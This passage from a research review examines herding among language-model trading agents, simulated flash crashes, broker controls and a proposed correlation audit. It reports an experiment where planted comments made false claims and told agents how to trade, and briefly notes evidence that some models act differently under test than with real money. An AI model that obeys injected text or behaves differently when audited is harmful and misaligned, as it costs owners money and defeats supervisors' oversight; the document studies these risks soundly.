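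The comments made a false claim and also told the agents to trade on the lower estimate, so the experiment partly measures how readily agents follow instructions in the text they read. *TRUSTTRADE* (Li, Gonsalves and colleagues, 2026) describes a related weakness in trading agents, which tend to treat all the sources they retrieve as equally reliable. An agent that does this would find it hard to ignore eight unanimous comments.

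None of this tested the effect of varying owners' instructions. A line such as "ignore anonymous commentary" might have protected some agents, and if enough owners had written one, the market might have stayed close to the true value. The experiment does show that changing the model isn't enough, since all three models failed in a similar way.

### Language models that have private tips

*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), a Federal Reserve study, seems at first to contradict Ross and colleagues. It repeated an experiment that other economists had run with 32 finance professionals in London. In the game, which is close to the copying example above, a share is worth 0 or 100, eight traders take turns, and each has a private tip that is right 70% of the time. In one version, the price adjusts fully to every trade, so traders should always follow their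 own tip. In the other, the dealer isn't sure that anyone has inside information and adjusts the price slowly, so copying can be profitable.

Four models took the professionals' place: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Amazon's Nova Pro. On average they followed their tips in 61% of decisions in the first version and 97% in the second, compared with 46% and 51% for the professionals. People made the same trade regardless of their tip in about 20% of decisions. The models did so in 0% to 9%, and in those cases they traded against the crowd.

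This independence was sometimes unwise. In nearly two thirds of their explanations, the agents calculated the share's value from their own tip alone. One agent with a bad tip bought at 15.52 because the tip implied a value of 30, even though the previous four traders had all sold.

In the second version, the models never copied, although copying would have been profitable in more than a third of decisions. By our calculation, two purchases in a row raise the price only to about 58, while a third trader with a bad tip should value the share at about 69 and buy. After Hansen and Lee told the models when theory favours following the crowd, the models followed it in 47% of decisions, and their average profit rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the game's currency. Each owner would therefore have a reason to add such advice, but an agent that follows it stops revealing its private information to the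 market.

Personas made almost no difference to how the models behaved. Hansen and Lee tried a human driven partly by greed and fear, a professional trader, a robo-adviser and a perfectly rational agent. The models did not use the profiles in their explanations. This matches the earlier evidence that a persona tends to matter only when it includes something specific about the decision.

Another variation shows how agents can make the same mistake without copying each other. Hansen and Lee originally used white for good tips and blue for bad ones. When they switched to red for good and green for bad, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got every decision wrong, buying on green and selling on red, even though its instructions explained the colours. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet wasn't affected. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wasn't herding by the study's definition, because each agent still responded to its own tip. But since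 most tips are right, most of its agents would have traded in the wrong direction.

### Language models that have to guess what others will do

*Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, tests a game more like a bank run. Investors in a fund decide whether to withdraw early, and staying becomes less attractive as more others leave. If the fund's investments are bad enough, everyone should leave, and if they are good enough, everyone should stay. In between, either outcome makes sense as long as everyone expects it.

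In that middle range, language-model investors with identical prompts formed different beliefs about what the others would do, so some left and some stayed. Anand and colleagues see this as a risk because it makes outcomes harder to predict. The risk may be smaller in a large population, where independent choices average out to a steady share of investors leaving. But a small change in the prompt's wording could shift that share by changing every investor's chance of leaving.

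Private information made these agents behave more alike. When each investor saw a slightly different estimate of the fund's quality instead of the exact figure, they formed a common belief about the others and followed nearly the same rule, leaving if the estimate fell below a cutoff. Suppose the cutoff is 50 and the estimates are all within two points of the truth. If the fund's quality is 45, everyone leaves, although no two investors saw the same number. In previous studies of private evidence, agents' errors cancelled out because they read substantially different documents. Here the private estimates were almost the same, so each agent had a good idea of what the others saw.

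Anand and colleagues also tested Q-learning, an older kind of algorithm that learns by trial and error which action pays best. Q-learning investors coordinated more reliably than the language models, but they withdrew too often when the fund could default. After a few bad outcomes from staying, they tended to withdraw, so they had little chance to learn that staying usually paid.

### Why the experiments disagree

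Much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers gave each agent to read. Hansen and Lee gave every agent its own tip, while Ross and colleagues gave every agent the same comments, and in both studies the agents relied on what they were given. A tendency to trust whatever is in the prompt would explain both results. It would also explain why the agents in De Marzo and colleagues' opinion experiments conformed so strongly, since their prompts contained almost nothing but other agents' opinions.

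The studies also measure different things. Hansen and Lee count only decisions in which an agent ignores its private information, so a thousand agents that all sell on the same headline wouldn't count as herding. Ross and colleagues measure that kind of similarity, but they compare different models, not different owners' agents built on one model. Anand and colleagues look at what agents believe about one another, which plays no part in the other two experiments. The models Hansen and Lee tested are old by now, and an agent that makes better use of the trading record might copy other traders more often.

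This suggests that, when owners use the same model, private information about a stock would do more than a persona to make their agents trade differently. The information has to really differ between owners, and it has to affect each agent's decisions even when every agent receives the same headline.

### Two hundred agents in a live market

In *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms*, Fayaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured copying and shared habits among agents that followed real prices. They gave 200 agents $100,000 each in pretend money to trade US shares for seven days in October 2026. The agents ran on Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol, Grok 4.6 or DeepSeek V4 Pro, in groups of ten. For each model, agents in one group worked in isolation, while agents in the other four could read one another's posts or notes. Every agent had the same basic instructions.

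Agents in the isolated groups converged without any copying. All 50 Opus agents bought shares in the chipmaker TSMC, including the ten that couldn't communicate. Five of those ten bought at the same price in the same second after the market opened.

Communication increased the overlap between agents' investments for some models. Fayaz and colleagues measured how much of two agents' money was in the same investments, leaving out a fund that tracks the whole market. For DeepSeek, the overlap was 14% in the isolated group and 30% to 40% in the groups that communicated. For Grok, it was 8% in the isolated group and 20% to 44% in the three groups with message boards. Two of the Opus groups with message boards had slightly less overlap than the isolated group, and another had more.

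The clearest difference was in selling. The table shows how many of a group's sales came within 30 minutes of another member's sale of the same investment.

| Model | Isolated group | Groups that communicated |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14% | 53% to 91% |
| Grok 4.6 | 31% | 40% to 75% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 34% | 60% to 83% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 53% | 62% to 71% |

Part of the increase could come from the overlap in holdings, since agents that own the same shares have more chances to sell them together. Each combination of model and type of communication had only one group, so luck could also explain some of the differences, although the increase appeared in all 16 groups that communicated.

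Copying seems to have been slow. Trading rules took one to four days to spread. The agents started each morning in an order they couldn't control, so some saw a groupmate's new post before trading and others didn't. Seeing the post made them more likely to reuse its wording but had no detectable effect on their trades that morning. In one Opus group, all ten agents eventually set orders to sell TSMC automatically if its price fell to a set level between $438 and $442, and eight of them chose $440. With real money, such orders could produce a small version of August 2007, because the first sales would push the price down toward the levels that trigger the others.

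Some agents tried to avoid herding. At least five members of a Grok group that shared notes wrote that their peers' holdings were crowded or that they wouldn't copy them, and the group's overlap stayed at 11%, close to the isolated group's 8%. Members of the Opus group staggered some of their selling prices to avoid all selling at once. The agents came up with these rules themselves, but an owner could presumably write them into an agent's instructions from the start. It is unknown whether the rules would work in a falling market, because the trades were pretend and couldn't move prices, so none of these agents had to sell into a fall that the others had caused.

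## A simulated crash with varied investors, and what supervisors can require

Wang and Saxena built a simulated market in which agents' sales lower the price and can make other agents sell. They ran it first with agents that all had the same prompt, then with five kinds of investor. This comparison is the most direct test so far of whether owners' instructions can prevent a crash.

### Three models and one share

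They first measured how three inexpensive models trade: GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They gave each model 108 situations, three times each. Each time, the model held 300 shares of Microsoft, JPMorgan or Exxon Mobil and had to buy, sell or hold. The price had moved by between −6% and +6% in the past five minutes, and the model had either just bought its shares or had lost 3% on them. Half of the situations also included a false, unsourced report that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was investigating the company's accounts.

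DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time they saw the report, and Luna sold in 77% of cases. When they sold, they nearly always sold their whole position. Without the report, the models differed much more. Luna never traded. DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases after a 6% fall if it was already losing money. Gemini often bought after a fall, but sold up to a third of the time if it was losing money.

The simulated market has one stock, with a constant true value of $100 per share. Each agent owns 300 shares and makes a decision every 240 seconds, about as long as one published trading agent takes to reason. The agents decide at different times. They sell with the probabilities measured for the models, and when they sell, they sell all their shares in one order. Other traders know the true value and buy 80 shares per second for every dollar that the price is below it. Wang and Saxena count a fall of at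 least 5% as a flash crash.

These settings determine how much selling the market can absorb. If someone sells 200 shares per second, the price has to fall $2.50 before the value traders will buy that many. A program that sold at this rate for ten minutes, 120,000 shares in total, lowered the price by 2.6%.

With no agents in the market, the false report lowered the price by 0.1%. With 100 DeepSeek agents, it caused a flash crash in 2% of runs. That share rose to 30% with 150 agents and 92% with 200. With 300 or more, the report caused a crash in every run, whichever model the agents used.

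By the arithmetic above, 200 agents selling evenly over 240 seconds should lower the price by only about $2.90. They lower it further because each sells its shares in one large order. In this market, a sale's effect on the price can grow fivefold as prices become more volatile, so a single order for 300 shares can lower the price by up to 60 cents. A few such orders arriving together can take the price below $95. When every agent split its sale into four smaller orders, 200 agents never caused a crash. But with more than about 340 agents, even evenly spread selling would lower the price by 5%, and 400 agents crashed the market in every run however they split their orders.

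The agents in these runs followed a table of probabilities, so Wang and Saxena also ran the simulation with Luna deciding live for each agent, based on prices that the agents' own sales had already moved. The market crashed in 9 of 10 runs with 200 agents and in all 5 runs with 400, the same as with the table.

### Five kinds of investor

Wang and Saxena varied the user layer by adding one sentence to the system prompt that made the investor a buy-and-hold saver, a momentum trader (who buys what is rising and sells what is falling), a value investor, a conservative retiree or a day trader. They assigned each persona to a fifth of the agents. The savers and value investors tended to hold after the false report, so DeepSeek agents chose to sell in 67% of decisions instead of 100%. With 200 agents, the market crashed in 4% of runs instead of 92%, but with 400 agents it still crashed in every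 run.

If 67% of 200 agents sell, the market has to absorb about as many shares as if 134 agents all sold. That is between the 100 agents that crashed the market in 2% of runs and the 150 that crashed it in 30%. At the same rate, 400 agents with personas sell about as many shares as 268 without them, which is more than enough for a crash. The personas therefore had about the same effect as removing a third of the agents.

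This is a large improvement for a population near the threshold, but it doesn't grow with the population. About three quarters of 400 agents would have to hold for the group to be as safe as 100 agents with one prompt. For 1,000 agents, the share would be nine tenths.

The arithmetic is approximate, because the 67% is an average over situations with rising and falling prices. Going by Luna's average of 77%, 200 Luna agents should do about as much damage as 154 DeepSeek agents, but they crashed the market almost as often as 200 DeepSeek agents. Presumably Luna sold more reliably once the price was falling.

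The personas also added a danger. Wang and Saxena simulated a crash in which an outside seller sold 220,000 shares in five minutes and the price fell by 9.2%. With one prompt, Luna's agents ignored the price and made no difference. With five personas, 400 Luna agents deepened the fall to 12.7%, because the momentum traders sold as the price dropped. The smaller selling program, which the market had easily absorbed before, now caused a flash crash in every run.

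Personas had mixed effects on DeepSeek, which sold on falling prices even without one. They reduced the outside crash from 17.3% to 14.1% with 400 agents, but increased the fall caused by the smaller program from 6.6% to 7.9%.

The same five sentences lowered the agents' average shock response to a headline but raised Luna's response to a price fall. The net effect depends on how many owners are savers and how many are momentum traders. Wang and Saxena used equal numbers of each, but nobody has published the proportions among real owners of trading agents.

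### When the orders arrive

Wang and Saxena varied other things that could differ between owners. The table shows how often the false report caused a crash, and how far the price fell in the crash that started outside the agents. The agents follow DeepSeek's probabilities in every row except the one with mixed models. The ranges for split orders cover all three models.

| What varies | Headline crashes, 200 agents | Headline crashes, 400 agents | Outside crash, 400 agents |
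|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 92% | 100% | 17.3% |
| Size of holdings | 100% | 100% | 18.1% |
| Three models mixed | 92% | 100% | 12.8% |
| Five personas | 4% | 100% | 14.1% |
| Each sale split in two | 13% to 17% | 100% | 13.2% |
| Each sale split in four | 0% | 100% | 11.2% |
| Only half the agents see the headline | 0% | 100% | 17.3% |
| Decision cycles of 60 to 600 seconds | 0% | 13% | 13.3% |

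Giving the agents different decision cycles helped most. When each agent's cycle was drawn at random between one and ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13% of runs, but 600 agents crashed it in 97%.

We can also express the effect of varied timing as an equivalent number of agents. An agent starts its next decision some time after the headline and needs a full cycle to finish it, so its order arrives between one and two cycles after the headline. That is one to two minutes for the fastest agents and 10 to 20 for the slowest. We calculate that the peak selling rate of this population is about 31% of the rate when every cycle lasts 240 seconds. At that peak, 400 agents sell about as fast as 123 on a common cycle, and 600 about as fast as 185. The measured crash rates, 13% with 400 agents and 97% with 600, fit these estimates reasonably well.

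Acting at different times gives the agents real but limited independence. They all still sell, but the value traders have more time to buy. If the agents worked through a checklist every 30 minutes, as OpenClaw's do by default, and their wake times were evenly staggered, we calculate that it would take nearly 2,600 of them, instead of 340, to lower the price by 5% through smooth selling.

The benefit is also easy to lose. Many owners will want their agents to act at the same time, such as when the market opens, and investors who expect others to sell have a reason to sell first. Faster agents do more harm in this market. When 400 DeepSeek agents made decisions every 60 seconds, the outside crash deepened to 35.9%.

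Mixing the three models didn't help against the false report, because agents built on all three sold in response to it. It helped in the outside crash because Luna's agents, a third of the total, didn't react to the price. Whether mixing helps therefore depends on whether the models respond differently to the particular shock.

Real hoaxes produced larger differences. Wang and Saxena replayed four of them, including a false tweet from the Associated Press's hacked account in 2013 about explosions at the White House and a false report in 2023 of an explosion at the Pentagon. DeepSeek and Gemini sold in at least 90% of cases in response to these two. Luna held in 318 of 324 cases, usually to wait for confirmation, so neither hoax moved a market of Luna agents. All three models sold every time in response to a fake press release about a company's accounts, copied from one that cost the technology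 company Emulex $2.2 billion in market value in 2000.

### Limits outside the model

Personas, mixed models and staggered timing all try to make agents respond differently. Wang and Saxena also tested controls that leave the agents' decisions alone and restrict what they can do:

- **An automatic halt** freezes an agent's new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within one minute, without waiting for the model.
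- **Hard limits** cap each agent's position and stop it from trading once it has lost 3% of the value of a full position.
- **A second source** has to confirm a headline before an agent may act on it.

The table compares these with the existing US exchange rule for large shares, which pauses trading if the price stays for 15 seconds at the edge of a band around its recent average. The table shows how far the price fell on average with 400 DeepSeek agents.

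| Control | False headline | Selling program | Outside crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Exchange pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Second source | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Automatic halt | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The halt and the hard limits work even if all the agents behave alike, because these controls depend on prices and losses, which a broker can observe regardless of what the agents have read or been told. All 400 agents may try to sell, but most of their orders never reach the market. In the equation for agents' actions, the halt sets every agent's shock response to zero for ten minutes, so the similarity of their responses has no effect during that time.

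The exchange pause did not start in any of the 300 headline runs with 200 or 400 agents. The rule that triggers it compares the price with its average over the previous five minutes. The agents' orders arrive over four minutes, so the average falls along with the price.

Requiring a second source protects only against false headlines, and only if that source is independent. When the second source wrongly confirmed a false headline for half of the 400 agents, the market still crashed in 88% of runs.

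Hard limits have to stop an agent from trading rather than make it sell. An instruction to sell after a 3% loss may be sensible for one owner, but it is dangerous when thousands share it. Wang and Saxena also tried stop-losses that triggered at a 3% loss. These are automatic sell orders, like those that agents set for TSMC in the live trading experiment. In 400 of 450 shocks, the price fell by more than half because each round of sales pushed more agents past their triggers.

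Halts could trap people in a share whose price should fall. To test this, Wang and Saxena lowered the true value by 8%. Without controls, the agents pushed the price about 10% below the new value, and their owners ended up 4 to 6 percentage points worse off than if they had held. With the halt and hard limits, the price settled within 0.1% of the new value. But the true value fell only once, and the value traders always knew what it was. In a longer decline, or one where nobody is sure of the value, owners who couldn't sell might lose more.

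The halt is also very sensitive. We calculate from the market's settings that a fall of roughly 0.2% within a minute triggers it, and two agents selling close together can cause a fall that large. In an hour without a shock, the halt stopped a market of 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times on average. A less sensitive version stopped it 1.5 times and still prevented most of the damage.

Regulators already require similar controls for older trading programs. In the US, the SEC's market access rule requires brokers to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. In the EU, firms that trade by algorithm must be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once. Wang and Saxena examined 15 academic designs for trading agents and found none that described a way to halt trading independently of the model. None of the seven designs with published code enforced a loss or position limit outside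 the model. These are research designs, and a broker that runs one may add its own limits.

### How many people use trading agents

This market, which 400 agents always crash, is about as deep as the market for a thinly traded share. The number of agents needed to cause a crash grows roughly in proportion to the market's depth, and 1,500 agents crashed a market five times as deep in every run.

That would be 1% of the agent accounts at one American broker. Robinhood (2026) reported in September that more than 150,000 customers had opened agentic trading accounts since May, and that agents were using its tools almost 30 million times a day. The first figure includes customers who opened an account but don't actively use it, and the second can include price lookups as well as orders.

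The comparison with the simulation also needs care because every simulated agent owns shares in the same company. If only 1% of 150,000 accounts held a particular company's shares, only 1,500 agents could sell them without borrowing. Owners' different holdings are therefore an important source of independence that the simulation leaves out. They help less when a shock affects the whole market or when all the agents favor the same share, as the Opus agents did with TSMC.

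The 150,000 customers connected agents of their own, which could run on many different models. In the same announcement, Robinhood introduced agents inside its app for people with no technical knowledge, who choose from a short list of models. 卜's report on the launch, *睡着觉也能炒股？*, names GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, and says that Robinhood has about 29 million users. Many users will probably choose Luna because it is free until the end of the year. It appears to be a later version of the Luna in Wang and Saxena's simulation and may respond differently.

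All the agents also get the same market data from Robinhood by default. Owners can pay for up to 11 additional services, such as satellite images or a tool that tracks social media posts about shares. These could give agents different evidence, although everyone who subscribes to the same service will get the same signal.

By default, the owner has to approve each trade, which should make the agents more independent. People look at their phones at different times, and some will reject the trade, so approval spreads out the orders and reduces their number. Owners can turn this setting off. Robinhood also plans a feature called Loops that lets an agent repeat a strategy around the clock. The company's first example is to check the market every morning and trade if certain conditions hold. Owners who use Loops that way without approving each trade would give up much of this protection.

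Other brokers have similar products. According to Finder's *Is Agentic Trading Safe?*, Public began offering agents in March 2026 and SoFi followed in June.

### What regulators have said

In June 2026, seven Democrats in the US House of Representatives sent the chair of the SEC 13 questions about these products (Foster and Sherman, 2026). They asked, among other things, whether the SEC had evaluated the risk of herding among agents "trained on similar data or optimized toward similar objectives", and whether it had required limits on positions and order sizes, or procedures for approving trades. They did not ask how many accounts use the same model, or how far customers' own instructions make their agents differ.

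They requested answers by July 31. The elmerdata.ai blog post *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (2026) reports that the SEC had not publicly replied by August 13, though it may have since.

In April 2026, US banking regulators replaced their long-standing guidance on how banks should test and monitor models. The new version excludes generative and agentic AI, as Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*. By contrast, the EU markets regulator ESMA holds a trading firm fully responsible for algorithms it gets from other companies.

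The Bank of England has been more specific about herding. In *Agents of change*, its deputy governor for financial stability, Breeden (2026), said that agents could amplify volatility if they "respond similarly to the same prompts or triggers". Trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but Breeden thought that could change quickly. One possible response is guardrails that limit or stop trading across the whole market if faulty models cause a meltdown. These would go further than the halt in Wang and Saxena's simulation, which stops only the agents.

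The Bank returned to the subject in its November financial stability assessment, which covers markets where many agents respond to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

In *Project Logos* (2026), the Bank for International Settlements, the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank are putting language-model agents in charge of portfolios in a simulated market. They plan to compare the agents with simpler rule-based traders, look for what makes the agents' behaviour correlated, and test ways to change it.

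Independence may conflict with supervisors' other goals. Researchers at the ECB suggested giving language-model investors private information to make them less unpredictable, but in the bank-run game described earlier, it also made them act more alike. A supervisor who wants predictable agents might welcome this, but one worried about everyone leaving at once would not.

### A correlation audit

Supervisors can't learn from simulations with invented personas how similarly real customers' agents would behave. That requires testing agents with the instructions, memory and holdings customers have given them. Such a correlation audit could work as follows.

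A broker draws a random sample of its agent accounts and makes a copy of each agent that can't place real orders. Each copy runs once on an ordinary day and once on the same day with a shock added, such as a false headline. Suppose account i holds hᵢ shares of the company, and rᵢ is the fraction it sells within, say, four minutes with the shock, minus the fraction it would have sold anyway. The shares sold because of the shock are

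F = h₁r₁ + h₂r₂ + … + hₙrₙ

scaled up from the sample to all accounts. The subtraction removes level differences, and multiplying by holdings gives large accounts more weight.

Suppose 1,000 accounts each hold 300 shares of a company, and the shock makes them sell 40% of those shares within four minutes. That is 120,000 shares, or 500 per second. In Wang and Saxena's market, the price would have to fall by about $6.25 before other traders would buy shares that fast. If the same sales took 30 minutes, the price would fall by about 83 cents. The audit therefore has to record when each agent acts as well as what it does.

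Testing many shocks matters as much as testing many accounts. A broker that tested 1,000 accounts of similar size on one headline could estimate, to within about 3 percentage points, the share of agents that would sell, but might learn little about how they would respond to the next headline. For example, DeepSeek sold every time on the report of an SEC investigation, but only 25% of the time on a fake tweet from the drug company Eli Lilly.

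The headlines also have to be new, because a model can recognize old ones. When the false tweet from 2013 included Barack Obama's name, Gemini usually recognized the hoax and sold in 28% of cases. When Wang and Saxena replaced the name with "the President", it sold in 96%. Running 1,000 accounts through 20 new shocks and one ordinary day would take 21,000 runs. This seems feasible, since Wang and Saxena made about 10,000 model calls in their live check alone, although a full agent may call its model several times per decision.

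An audit needs a second round, because agents also respond to the price falls they cause. If an audit of Luna's five personas had stopped after the headline, it would have found fewer sales than with one prompt and missed the momentum traders. In the second round, the broker could show each agent the fall that the first round's sales would have caused.

To find out why the agents sell together, an auditor could also run the two comparisons described earlier, one replacing the user layers and the other replacing the model.

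No single company has all the necessary data:

| Data | Who is likely to have it | What the audit needs it for |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and settings | AI company or broker | Running the same agent and counting accounts per model |
| Instructions and memory | Owner, or the company that hosts the agent | Reproducing the user layer |
| News and data feeds, with arrival times | Broker and data companies | Finding out which agents receive the shock, and when |
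| Holdings, cash and loans | Broker | Working out how much each agent can sell |
| Schedules and approval settings | Owner or broker | Predicting when orders arrive and whether a person can stop them |
| Past orders and human overrides | Broker | Checking the audit against real events |

Ren and colleagues list ten kinds of record, including most of those in the table, that a reviewer needs to reconstruct one decision by a trading agent. None of the studies they reviewed recorded all ten. They found that agents don't reliably repeat a decision when they get identical inputs, so an auditor needs to run each test several times. They also found that AI companies update the models they host, so an audit result can go out of date without any owner changing anything.

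Instructions and memory are the most sensitive part, because they can describe an owner's debts or health. 卜 reports that Robinhood's agreements with the AI companies bar them from keeping customers' conversations, so those companies couldn't supply the data later. The broker could instead run the tests itself and send the supervisor only the totals for each model, share and minute. All brokers would have to use the same shocks on the same timetable for their totals to be combined.

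Agents may also behave differently in a test than with real money. Breeden mentions evidence that some models do this. Brokers could check for this by comparing the audit's predictions with what agents sold after real headlines.

That check would be the only one available for agents that customers run on their own computers and connect to a broker, as the first 150,000 Robinhood customers did. The broker sees the agents' orders but may not know their instructions or even which model they use. A supervisor could still count how many of these accounts sell the same share within minutes of the same headline, and compare that with the selling by customers who trade by hand.
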